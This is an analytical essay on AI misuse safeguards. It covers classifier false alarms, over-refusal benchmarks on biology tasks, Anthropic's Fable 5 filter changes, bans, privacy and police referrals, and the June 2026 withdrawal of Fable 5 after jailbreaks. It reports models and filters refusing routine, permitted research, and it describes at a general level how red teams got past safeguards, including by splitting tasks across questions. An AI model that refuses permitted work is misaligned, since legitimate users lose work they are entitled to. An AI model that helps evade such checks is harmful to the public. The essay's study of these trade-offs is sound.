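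Names are much less useful for ordinary accounts, because the name on a fraudulent account doesn't help another company recognize the user. Payment details, internet addresses and patterns of activity may be more useful. Anthropic says it shares technical indicators of distillation with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities, and in some cases industry partners had seen the same actors on their own platforms. That is encouraging, but every laboratory has a commercial reason to stop rivals from copying its models, and those campaigns were huge. One person asking about a pathogen from three accounts leaves far fewer indicators to share.

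Sun and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from their proof. Their possible remedies include linking identities reliably and making new ones harder to create. A shared list would help with the first, and identity checks with the second. Neither affects someone running an open-weight model, so both will become less useful if those models keep catching up.

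## What false alarms cost legitimate users

On a very large service, even a tiny false-positive rate interrupts many people. For example, a service might handle 100 million exchanges a day, 100 of them malicious. Its classifier might catch 90 of those and flag 0.05% of all traffic, the share Anthropic's probe-based filter would have refused in its December 2025 trial.

- flagged exchanges: 100,000,000 × 0.0005 = 50,000
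- malicious share of the flags: 90 / 50,000 = 0.18%

Of the classifier's 50,000 flags, about 90 (0.18%) are correct. The other 49,910 interrupt people who meant no harm, even though the classifier wrongly flags only one harmless exchange in 2,000. Catching all 100 malicious exchanges would raise the correct share only to 0.2%.

If a flagged request goes to a weaker model, most people flagged by mistake lose little. If each flag led to a ban, the service would ban nearly all its regular users within a year. Someone who has 20 exchanges a day has 7,300 a year, and with a 0.05% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of avoiding one all year is 0.9995⁷³⁰⁰, or less than 3%. If each flag led to a police report, officers would receive 50,000 reports a day, with about 555 mistaken reports for each correct one.

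A second check can shrink the list, but for half the remaining flags to be correct, it would have to keep all 90 malicious exchanges and clear 99.8% of the harmless exchanges on it. Those are the harmless exchanges that look most like attacks.

False alarms also affect some users more than others. Suppose a filter wrongly flags about 0.05% of all exchanges. If professional biologists and security staff produce 1% of the traffic but receive 80% of the false alarms (both figures are invented), the filter would wrongly flag about 4% of their exchanges. A biologist who has 25 exchanges a day would get about one false alarm a day.

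### Routine biology and concealed threats

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents that analyse biological data refuse legitimate tasks and how often they help with hazardous ones. Fourteen experts wrote 107 tasks. The 61 "Routine" tasks come from published research. One of them, designing small proteins that bind to cobra toxin, resembles work on antivenom. The 46 "Red-Team" tasks are fictional projects with a concealed hazard. In one, the user asks for help producing a protein, and only the attached sequence file reveals that it is toxic.

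The team tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in 16 pairings of a model with a harness, the software that lets it open files and run tools. Each pairing attempted every task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on Red-Team tasks, which were concealed threats. Nearly every pairing refused Routine tasks more often than Red-Team tasks. Most refusals came from the providers' filters, which the team could identify from the messages they returned. With GPT-5.5, filters blocked 40% of Routine tasks and the model itself declined 4%.

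Wintermute and colleagues attribute the filters' errors to surface wording, noting that the systems that refused the most routine work also refused the most threats, with a correlation of 0.91. That correlation would also appear if some providers were simply stricter about biology. The study's design also favours their explanation, because the Routine tasks contained many alarming words and the experts wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid them. The study is good evidence that filters do badly when wording is misleading, but it can't show how often that happens in an ordinary laboratory.

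When the team asked agents to judge a task's risk instead of performing it, GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused slightly more of the Red-Team tasks, between 14.5% and 19.6%, compared with 13% before. Few runs got past the filters, so this gain is uncertain. LatchBio, which helped build the test, later reported that an updated version of xAI's Grok 4.6 had the best combined score so far for refusing disguised threats and completing routine research.

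SecureBio's *BioTIER* reports much milder over-refusal. Fifteen specialists wrote 542 questions in three groups: 249 that a model should refuse for almost everyone, 149 dual-use questions that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 harmless questions that it should always answer. SecureBio asked 52 models each question ten times. Refusal rates in the first two groups ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless questions, but Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. The harmless questions these two models refused were mostly close to dangerous subjects.

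The two tests differ partly in the length of the work. *BioTIER* uses single questions, whereas a refusal at any step of an agent's task can ruin the whole task. A filter that wrongly stopped a hypothetical 2% of steps would interrupt about 45% of 30-step tasks.

The two groups also disagree about what a false alarm is. SecureBio thinks a model should refuse to give an ordinary user detailed methods for engineering viruses. Wintermute and colleagues treat work adapted from the published literature as legitimate, so some of the refusals they report might be correct by SecureBio's standard. Wintermute's group acknowledges that even an ideal agent might refuse some Routine tasks, and that each developer has to choose how strict to be.

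SecureBio argues that safety and usefulness don't trade off one for one, and its best example is Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Between May and July 2026, the share of dangerous questions the model refused rose from 45.5% to 73.5%, while the share of harmless ones it answered changed by no more than about two percentage points. A filter accounted for almost all the refusals in July and none in May. This shows that a fairly permissive system can become safer with little effect on harmless questions. Google might not be able to match Sonnet 4.6 with so little effect, however, because the dangerous questions Gemini still answers may be the ones that look most like ordinary science.

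A single score can hide this problem. *RefusalBench* (2026), another biology test, uses Youden's J, which here is the share of dangerous requests refused minus the share of harmless ones refused. By this measure, Sonnet 4.6 scores about 73 points on *BioTIER* and the updated Gemini scores between 69 and 74, yet Gemini answers about seven times as many of the dangerous questions as Sonnet. Youden's J weights both error rates equally, which few people would accept for questions about pandemics.

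### Claude Fable 5 from June to September

Anthropic reported its progress on false alarms in much more detail than its progress on missed biology requests:

| Date in 2026 | Change | Published on false alarms | Published on harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology blocked | Fallbacks in under 5% of sessions, including correct ones | No universal cyber jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of a public bounty |
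| June 30 | New cybersecurity classifier | More false alarms in routine coding, with no figure | One reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases |
| August 7 | Narrower biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | The classifier "would still generally trigger", with no figure |
| September 1 | Fable 5.1, with new cybersecurity classifiers | 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity | Full marks on a recall test, plus attack tests |

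Anthropic applied the 85% figure to all biology-related fallbacks in August, but to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine in September. A student, or a patient reading test results, would notice the improvement, but requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus. The Next Web's *'Access versus catastrophe'* quoted an observer who joked that Fable 5 still refused to answer a basic question about human reproduction.

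Some of the 60% reduction in unwanted cybersecurity blocks came from a change in the rules. The new rules let Fable 5.1 search source code for vulnerabilities but not write exploits for them. If such searches had made up 30 of every 100 unwanted blocks (an invented figure), allowing them would have removed those 30 without making the classifier more accurate. Anthropic also trained the classifier to react less to plainly defensive work, such as patching known flaws, but it still blocked more of that work than the filters on Claude Opus 5 did.

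Anthropic says the new version of its biology classifier is better at separating harmless requests from dual-use ones. This is plausible, but the company published no miss rate from before or after the change, so an outsider can't tell from the August announcement how much more accurate the classifier became and how much more lenient.

The cybersecurity evidence is much better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports that the classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful requests, meaning they caught essentially all of them. That result doesn't show how they would do on harder requests, so the attack tests are more informative. Fable 5.1 was about as hard for Anthropic's automated attacker to break as Fable 5. Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, used about 74 hours and 6,500 requests without getting a working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. In four sessions, its testers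 got an exploit by splitting up the task, but a weaker model had to supply the critical steps. An automated attacker from another company, Gray Swan, got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or dual-use questions.

The same document shows that the model's trained refusals weakened slightly. With the filters off and no added instructions, Fable 5.1 gave harmful help on 5.3% of harmful single requests, up from 3.1% for Fable 5. It refused none of the harmless requests in the matching test, compared with 0.01% for Fable 5. These tests cover 16 policy areas, and Anthropic attributes most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 to illegal drugs, so the results provide little evidence about weapons. But in longer conversations about biological weapons, the unfiltered Fable 5.1 also did worse than Fable 5. The safety instructions on Claude.ai helped close that gap.

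### Words, thresholds and suspects

Mistakes in refusal training affect everyone who uses certain words or phrasings. A novelist and a virologist who ask the same question get the same refusal, and neither can appeal, though either can explain further or rephrase. This burden looks small for the newest models. Fable 5.1 refused only 0.34% of harmless requests on sensitive topics on Claude.ai, before its filters were applied.

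Filters wrongly block some legitimate requests that resemble dangerous ones, and adding a safety margin makes them block more. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. It would prefer to allow many low-risk dual-use requests, but its classifiers for Fable 5 blocked "a large fraction" of them to avoid missing high-risk ones. The people affected are often defenders. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, told CSO that Fable 5 had rerouted routine incident response and basic forensic work in early tests.

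Another practitioner told SecurityBrief US that Anthropic had reported a false-positive rate of roughly 5%, but that legitimate security prompts triggered the filters far more often. The 5% was actually an upper limit on the share of all Fable sessions with any fallback, so the rate for legitimate security prompts could still be much higher, and that rate matters more to a security team.

Some specialists have to verify their identity to avoid false alarms. Anthropic listed reverse-engineering malware as a benign use of Fable 5, so by its own account, blocking that work was probably a mistake. Yet Anthropic later warned on a help page that its classifiers may interrupt malware analysis on generally available models, and told affected professionals to apply for verified access.

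User tracing leaves most legitimate users undisturbed, because a reviewer can clear a flag without interrupting anyone. But it can harm the few people whom the provider wrongly suspects much more seriously than blocking does. In *Cyber Abuse deactivation appears to be a classifier false positive*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a recruiter describes losing a ChatGPT account after pasting in the résumés of security specialists. The résumés contained terms such as "exploit development" because the candidates had done that work for clients. The recruiter says OpenAI rejected the appeal with what seemed to be a form letter and said it would consider no further appeals. Nobody has confirmed this story. If it is accurate, the recruiter lost a work tool because of other people's job histories, whereas a filter would have blocked only one request.

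### Appeals and notices

Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), up from a reported 1.45 million in the previous half-year. It received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. These figures cover bans for any reason, including using Claude from an unsupported country, and don't show how many involved dangerous-capability requests.

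About 3.5% of banned accounts appealed, and about 11% of those appeals, or 42,000, succeeded. The number of wrongful bans is probably higher than that, because some innocent people give up or open a new account. If the accounts that didn't appeal had been wrongly banned at the same rate, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes in total. That is probably far too high, since someone running thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal. A provider could get a better estimate by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of all bans.

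A banned user can appeal by logging in and filling out a form. Anthropic warns that replies may be slower than usual, and the delay matters if the account holds a researcher's current work, although banned users can still export at least some of their data. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the whole account, so a few flagged employees at a business can cause problems for all their colleagues.

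Fable users see a notice when a filter diverts their request. When Anthropic gave up hidden safeguards in June, it warned that keeping visible ones robust would mean more false positives until the classifiers improved, according to the statement reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Making the safeguards visible therefore means more interruptions for honest users.

### For and against blocking too much

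Anthropic defends over-blocking. It set its classifiers to catch some requests "that we know are likely benign" because a wider margin lets fewer dangerous ones through. It argues that capable attackers in biology know how to disguise a weapons project as ordinary research, and that misuse "could potentially be catastrophic". It found that Fable 5 could give such attackers help they couldn't get elsewhere. It preferred a broad filter to delaying the whole model, and it considers a fallback to Opus far better than a refusal.

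A rough calculation with invented figures shows why this argument is attractive. Suppose each of the 49,910 daily false alarms in the opening example wastes ten minutes of a user's time, valued at $100 an hour. The yearly cost is about $300 million. If a biological catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, the filter pays for itself if it reduces the yearly chance of one by 0.03 percentage points. With a higher damage estimate, the required reduction would be smaller.

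Critics reply that wasted minutes are the wrong measure because they leave out the harm to people from a delayed treatment or an unpatched hospital server. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle of American Wetware, who worked on *BioSecBench-Refusal*, on using frontier AI for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration". False alarms can also drive customers away. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its interventions.

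The critics' stronger objection is that blocking may add little safety. Wintermute and colleagues found systems that refused legitimate research while missing concealed threats. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* adds that even the strictest filters offer little practical security if capable, permissive open-weight models are freely available. In SecureBio's test, DeepSeek-V3.1 answered 379 of the 398 questions that models should refuse to answer for the public.

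Neither finding is conclusive. SecureBio recorded whether models gave the substance of what was requested, but not whether it was accurate or usable, so DeepSeek's answers don't show that it can substitute for Fable. The strictest systems in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, Anthropic's Opus models, also stopped the most concealed threats. Blocking by subject doesn't depend on detecting disguised requests, which is an advantage while nobody can build a more precise filter, but the same legitimate users bear the burden for as long as the block lasts. Twelve weeks after Fable 5's launch, its successor was still redirecting virologists to Opus.

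## Privacy and reports to the police

When a filter misclassifies a virologist's question as an attack and sends it to a weaker model, the provider can delete the question a moment later. But a provider that relies on tracing has to keep the question, and perhaps a scan of the virologist's passport as well. Storing these records puts the virologist's privacy at risk even if every reviewer judges correctly, because a thief can steal them, a court can demand them, and the company can use them for other purposes.

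### What each approach collects

| Approach | What it needs in order to work | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Nothing beyond the conversation the model is answering | Until the answer is finished |
| Platform filter | The request and the answer | Long enough to score them |
| Log review | Conversations, and something that ties them to an account | Days to years |
| Identity check | A passport or other document, a selfie, sometimes an employer's name | As long as the provider wants to be able to name the user |

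Building the first two safeguards also takes data. For example, Yuan and colleagues tested safe-completions on thousands of real ChatGPT prompts. But a developer can do that work with some users' conversations or with synthetic examples, and then give the finished model and filter to a hospital that doesn't let anyone store its prompts.

How long a provider stores exchanges matters as much as how many it stores. Suppose a user has 20 exchanges a day. A provider that keeps all of them for 30 days holds 600 at any time. A provider that keeps only the 0.05% its classifier flags, but for two years, holds about seven (20 × 730 × 0.0005 = 7.3). The second store is far less intrusive, although its seven exchanges are the ones that look worst out of context.

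Thieves often reach this kind of data through a supplier. In November 2025 an attacker took OpenAI users' names and email addresses, but no conversations, from Mixpanel, an analytics company OpenAI used. Leaks of identity documents do more damage. The chat service Discord said in October 2025 that a breach at an outside support firm may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users, who had sent them to prove their age. AI companies that use Persona to check passports run a similar risk.

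Courts can override a company's deletion schedule. In 2025 a federal court in New York, hearing the New York Times' copyright suit against OpenAI, ordered the company to keep ChatGPT conversations it would normally have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. The order stayed in force for about four months and exempted business customers with zero data retention. The court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, although the suit had nothing to do with what those users had done. Anthropic also keeps conversations past its 30-day limit if the law requires it.

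Companies also reuse the conversations they store. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive and personal, to improve OpenAI's models. That programme was unrelated to catching attackers, but it shows that stored conversations can be used for more than one purpose. Because Anthropic keeps business logs for safety, customers have to trust its promise not to train on them, which they wouldn't need to do if it kept no logs.

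### When a provider may or must disclose

In the United States, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from voluntarily giving the contents to the government. A company may do so, but doesn't have to, if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. Congress wrote the Act with email and remote storage in mind, so lawyers can argue about how far it covers a conversation with a model.

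The clearest federal reporting duty concerns child sexual abuse material, which companies must report once they know of it but don't have to search for. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page counts 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026. No comparable federal duty applies when a user asks how to grow a pathogen.

The wording of European law goes further. Article 18 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to promptly inform the authorities if it suspects a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It is debatable whether this duty applies to chatbots, because the definition of hosting fits a social network better than a private chat with a model. The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, also allows a company to give personal data to the police in some circumstances, such as to protect someone's life, but only as much as is necessary.

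When the police approach a company first, they usually need legal papers. OpenAI asks American authorities for a subpoena or similar order before disclosing account details, and a warrant before disclosing conversations. Its Irish subsidiary, which serves users in most of Europe, requires an order authorised by an Irish judge, and police elsewhere normally have to go through their governments. If investigators need time, OpenAI will preserve a user's data for 90 days and then for another 90. It tells the user before disclosing anything, unless the law forbids that or the warning could be dangerous.

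These are the requests OpenAI has received. The disclosure figures for the second half of 2025 come from OpenAI's report for that period:

| What the authorities asked for | Requests, July–December 2025 | Requests that led to disclosure | Requests, January–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account details | 224 | 146 | 620 |
| Conversations | 75 | 62 | 146 |
| Emergency disclosure | 10 | 1 | 28 |

Requests rose from 309 to 794 in half a year. OpenAI disclosed data for only one of the ten emergency requests in 2025, so the police evidently don't get a conversation automatically by claiming an emergency.

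A company can also go to the police on its own initiative, and its privacy policy then matters more. Anthropic's policy, in force since September 10, 2026, lets it share personal data if it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". That wording is broader than the emergency exception in American law, because it covers property and doesn't require urgency. The difference could matter in cybersecurity, where someone copying a company's customer records threatens property but usually nobody's life. The policy can't override a statute, however, so if the Stored Communications Act applies, Anthropic would also need one of the Act's exceptions, such as the user's consent.

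### Threats of violence

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, a little over two a day. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says It Made Over 200 Law Enforcement Referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the figure in an October 30 post, without breaking it down by outcome or place. Rijo's *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) points out in its headline image that OpenAI offered no baseline. Without figures for an earlier quarter, outsiders can't tell whether the company has become quicker to call the police. OpenAI plans to publish more data and some anonymised examples in early 2027.

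As the table above shows, police asked OpenAI for conversations 146 times in six months. If the third quarter was typical, OpenAI now refers users to the police more often than the police bring it a warrant for a user's conversations. Only OpenAI's own staff review these referrals, whereas a judge reviews a warrant.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes that review. Automated systems flag an account, and trained staff read the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's earlier behaviour. Most enforcement, including bans for violence, stays between OpenAI and the user. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases further and notifies the police when it finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported that, as of September 2025, OpenAI did not refer users at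 risk of self-harm to the police, citing privacy. The reviewers may also be overstretched. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing messages it has to read.

On September 26, 2026, a woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office in Florida, and the next day she wrote that she had a new gun. Anthropic's automated monitoring flagged the messages, and a human team read them and told the police. By September 30, four days after the first message, she faced a felony charge under a Florida law against written threats of mass shootings or terrorism. According to Constantin (2026), in *'You are never truly anonymous'*, the sheriff said she had described using AI like a "diary". The published facts don't establish whether she meant the threat, in which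 case the report may have saved lives, or was venting and now faces a felony charge over something she thought was private.

Anthropic has also reported users whose threats its own staff doubted. *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (The San Francisco Focal, 2026) cites police records of at least nine reports in 2026 about threats to the company's staff and offices. Five of those threats came through Claude or customer support, and each time Anthropic gave the police identifying details, such as names and billing addresses. In July, one user threatened to bomb the San Francisco headquarters that afternoon. Anthropic reported the threat the next day, and its analyst told the police he didn't find it credible because no attack had happened. A man in Oklahoma threatened to come to the office with a pistol after a dispute over a refund. He later said that Anthropic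 had been right to report him and that he still had his account.

Reporting a bomb threat is hard to fault. But Anthropic was both the reviewer and the potential victim in these cases, which gave it a reason to report more readily than if a stranger had been threatened. The American Prospect also quotes Anthropic's account of a "person-of-interest process" that tracks concerning behaviour over time, and some of the people Anthropic reported were already on its security team's list.

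On February 10, 2026, a shooter in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed eight people, six of them children, and then herself. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025, after automated tools and human reviewers detected misuse, but didn't tell the police. This was because it judged that the activity didn't show an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm, according to The Gentle Light's summary of a CBC report. About a dozen employees had urged the company to notify the authorities, according to AI Law Wiki's *News Canada OpenAI Privacy Investigation 2026*. The shooter got around the ban with a second account, paNOW reported.

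The ban therefore achieved little by itself. It closed one account, but the person who had alarmed the reviewers could still open another, and the police didn't know what she had written to ChatGPT. Nobody can say whether a report eight months before the attack would have prevented it, because police might have visited and found nothing to act on. But most of the loss of privacy had already happened when OpenAI read the conversations, and the community got almost no protection from it.

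Canadian regulators have criticised OpenAI over both privacy and disclosure to the authorities. Engadget's *Canadian officials claim OpenAI violated federal and provincial privacy laws* covers the findings of an investigation into how the company handled personal data, which began in 2023, years before the Tumbler Ridge shooting. When the findings came out, Privacy Commissioner Philippe Dufresne said the shooting raised a separate question about what duty organisations should have to disclose risks to the authorities. A company can't resolve that question by collecting less data, because it would then have less to disclose.

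### Weapons and cyberattacks

None of these reports concerned help with a pathogen or an exploit. OpenAI's 200 referrals may include some that did, but its post was about preventing violence and doesn't break them down by type. Anthropic has shared information on cyberattackers with governments, as in the cases it published in September. Much of that information describes organised groups and their methods, which is quite different from giving local police one user's name and address.

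The cases of violence are an imperfect guide to dangerous-capability requests. A written threat can be a crime by itself, as it is in Florida, so the conversation is the evidence. Developing a biological weapon is a crime, but asking why a cell culture keeps dying is not, even if the person asking intends harm. A police officer who receives 40 such questions and a name may have no grounds for an arrest and no way to judge the science. A report about biology would have to go to specialists who could find out whether the user had a laboratory, had ordered DNA or had a legitimate reason to ask.

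Requiring a risk to be imminent also suits shootings better than weapons projects. Someone who has bought a gun may act tonight, while someone learning to grow a virus may be a year from success. A provider that waits until the danger is imminent may already have given the user every answer, but one that reports in the first week will mostly report students. OpenAI's criteria partly allow for this, since they accept that a user may never state a target, a method or a date. For biology, it would make sense to replace imminence with a measure of the user's progress, and to require stronger evidence of intent in exchange.

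### Objections to monitoring

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, graded technology companies for years on whether they required a warrant before handing over the contents of messages, told users about government requests and published how many they received. OpenAI's policy on government requests meets all three standards, at least for American users. But a company can report a user to the police on its own initiative without meeting the first two. No judge has to approve the report, and OpenAI's promise to notify users applies to government demands, so a user it reports might not find out until an officer arrives.

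The LessWrong post *Anthropic's new privacy policy* objects that Anthropic's page on government requests says the company will require a warrant or subpoena except when harm is imminent, but its privacy policy requires only good faith. The post argues that a company under pressure will fall back on the privacy policy, because that is the binding text. I think the objection is partly unfair, since the page covers what the police ask for, while the policy also covers what Anthropic volunteers.

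 But it does leave users guessing about when Anthropic will volunteer something.

Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, objects that Anthropic has published no threshold for reporting users to the police. OpenAI has at least described its threshold as "imminent and credible". A detailed threshold would help people evade it, but a company could still publish how many users it reports, for what kinds of danger, and how many of those reports were mistaken.

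Making the reports compulsory would create a legal problem in the United States. The Fourth Amendment restricts searches by the government, not by a company acting on its own. If Congress ordered AI companies to search conversations for signs of weapons work, a defendant could argue that the company had acted as a government agent and searched without a warrant.

Monitoring may also discourage people from asking lawful questions. The best evidence comes from the period after Edward Snowden revealed, in June 2013, how widely American intelligence agencies monitored the internet. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney, in *Chilling Effects: Online Surveillance and Wikipedia Use* (2016), found that views of 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects, all legal to read, dropped abruptly after the news and then kept declining. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker found a similar effect in Google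 searches across eleven countries, where people searched less for terms they thought might get them into trouble with the US government.

Both studies compare behaviour before and after one event, so other news may account for part of the change. They also concern spying by governments. People may worry less about a company that reports a few hundred users a quarter, or they may worry more, because they tell a chatbot things they would never type into an encyclopedia. For dangerous-capability requests, fear of being reported would probably deter students, journalists and worried patients from asking about toxins, outbreaks and malware. Refusals and filters can discourage these people too, but people who are refused know what they were denied, whereas those who fear a police file may never ask.

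The usual reply is that users of powerful tools shouldn't expect privacy. The sheriff in the Florida case told AI users that "you are never truly anonymous". Banks monitor payments, laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens register their staff, and many employers already watch for misuse by insiders. American courts have long held that people lose some constitutional protection for records they hand to a company. The Supreme Court limited that rule in 2018 by requiring a warrant for phone location history.

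This reply is convincing for someone who applies for Claude Mythos or Daybreak Red, knows the terms and wants the model for professional work. It is much weaker for an ordinary chatbot, where the same account may contain a question about malware, a draft divorce letter and a description of a medical symptom. Greenblatt's proposal to put advanced biology in a separate service would help, because the provider could monitor that service closely without reading people's personal conversations.

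### Designs that store less

In a discussion of age checks and parental controls, Tech Policy Press' *Teen Safety Is the Price of Admission for OpenAI and Its Peers* questions whether safety and privacy must conflict. Some designs for business customers reduce the conflict, but each makes misuse harder to detect or trace.

The simplest option is zero data retention with live filtering. The provider analyses each prompt and answer and then discards them, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains. The filter can still stop a plainly dangerous request, and the provider can still count how often an account triggers it. But if an attacker splits a project into twenty harmless-looking questions, nobody can connect them afterwards. When the provider learns of a new jailbreak, it can block future attempts but can't search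 old traffic for people who have already used the method, and after an attack it has no list of victims to warn.

Another design keeps summaries without identities. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* describes how Anthropic gave three outside research groups aggregate findings from real conversations. In 2024, Anthropic had published Clio, a system for this kind of work. A model summarises each conversation without private details, software groups similar summaries, and the system drops groups that are too small. A provider could use this to learn that questions about a certain toxin had doubled in a month. It is poorly suited to finding one attacker, because dropping small groups to protect people with unusual questions also hides anyone with an unusual weapon. If the minimum group were 100 conversations (an invented figure), someone who had 40 about an obscure pathogen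 would not appear in the results. The provider could attach account numbers to the summaries, but then it would be tracing users again.

Private Safety Processing, the system OpenAI was testing in August, sends the company only a narrow safety signal. The customer can keep the data on its own systems, or OpenAI can store it under encryption keys that the customer controls, according to Axios. The narrow signal protects the customer's secrets, but OpenAI learns mostly about the kinds of misuse it defined in advance. When a signal arrives, OpenAI can't read the conversation to see whether the user is a criminal or a security teacher. Without the customer's help, it couldn't find out and would have little to give the police.

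Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets customers keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of the traffic for stolen credentials and attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and send any alerts to the customer. Anthropic designed the arrangement with more than 100 companies, including large banks. Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, so a bank could hold its own logs but still let Anthropic's reviewers read flagged conversations.

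Of the three designs for businesses, this one preserves the most ability to detect misuse, because automated systems can still connect requests made on different days. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* adds that customers store the data under their own retention policies, so a customer that keeps little data would leave little for a later investigation.

If a customer chooses all the options, Anthropic mainly gives up its own access to the evidence. Its investigators could no longer read the prompts to work out whom an attacker had targeted, as they did in the September cases. If the systems analyse each customer's traffic separately, they would also miss an attacker who used one company's stolen key for half a task and another's for the rest. The customer would also largely decide whether to call the police, and might prefer to dismiss an employee quietly.

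A front company that qualified for the arrangement would receive the alerts about its own conduct and could use them to learn what the monitoring detects. Real-time filters would still apply, and Anthropic decides which customers are eligible, so the risk depends on how well it checks them. A large bank is unlikely to be a front for a weapons project, and it could negotiate for this much privacy. The woman in Florida who used Claude as a diary did not have that option.

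## How much leakage is acceptable? The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

Every safeguard lets some dangerous requests through, so someone has to decide how much leakage to accept. The US Commerce Department made that decision for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Three days after the model's release, the department responded to a reported bypass with an order that led Anthropic to take the model offline worldwide for more than two weeks.

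### From the release to the recall

In April 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos Preview, its first model of this class, only to selected cyber defenders because it thought no existing safeguard was strong enough for a public release. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted that the public version followed less than three months later, on June 9. Anthropic now considered its filters robust enough, but it warned at launch that probably nobody could rule out universal jailbreaks and that the UK AI Security Institute had made progress towards one. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports, quoting the head of the institute's red team, Xander Davies, that the team got harmful answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, it could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious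 task.

On the evening of June 11, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told administration officials that its researchers had also got past Fable 5's safeguards. The researchers' method exposed several software flaws, and the model wrote code demonstrating an exploit for one of them. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning.

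At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a government licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably verify nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut Fable 5 off for everyone. It also disabled Mythos 5. Tom Tugendhat, a British member of parliament, complained that dozens of British hospitals and companies had lost access overnight.

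On June 26 the department let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again, and on June 30 it withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### What each safeguard did

Trained refusals did not stop Amazon's method, since the model found the flaws and wrote the demonstration. The classifiers also failed to block it, even though Anthropic had given them an unusually wide safety margin. Anthropic calls the behaviour a borderline case that the classifiers should have blocked out of caution.

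The 30-day logs covered only three days of traffic when the order came. Investigators could still have searched them for anyone else who had used the method, and the results would have been some of the most useful evidence in the dispute. In its account of the episode, Anthropic doesn't say whether they did, or whether its monitoring had noticed Amazon's researchers before Amazon called.

Anthropic also did not check users' nationality. It had vetted the organisations that Mythos 5 users belonged to, but confirming that a bank is genuine doesn't show which of its engineers hold foreign passports. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the June 26 letter covered the approved organisations together with their foreign employees. Anthropic then had to know only which organisation a user belonged to.

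A nationality check would have let American users keep their access, but it wouldn't have fixed the fault in the filters. The bypass worked for anyone who knew it, so an American criminal could have kept using it.

### The government's case

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick said he feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). David Sacks, co-chair of the President's science and technology advisory council, gave a public account the next day. According to Tom's Hardware, he said a partner trusted by both sides had broken the guardrails that separate the public model from Mythos's unrestricted hacking abilities. He said officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, that Amodei refused,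 and that the administration then acted "reluctantly".

Officials therefore worried less about the flaws Amazon had found than about what else the same weakness might give access to. Unlike Amazon's researchers, who reported what they found, a foreign intelligence service would have kept quiet and continued. The British institute's results support this worry, because its testers went from single answers to multi-step tasks with two more days of work.

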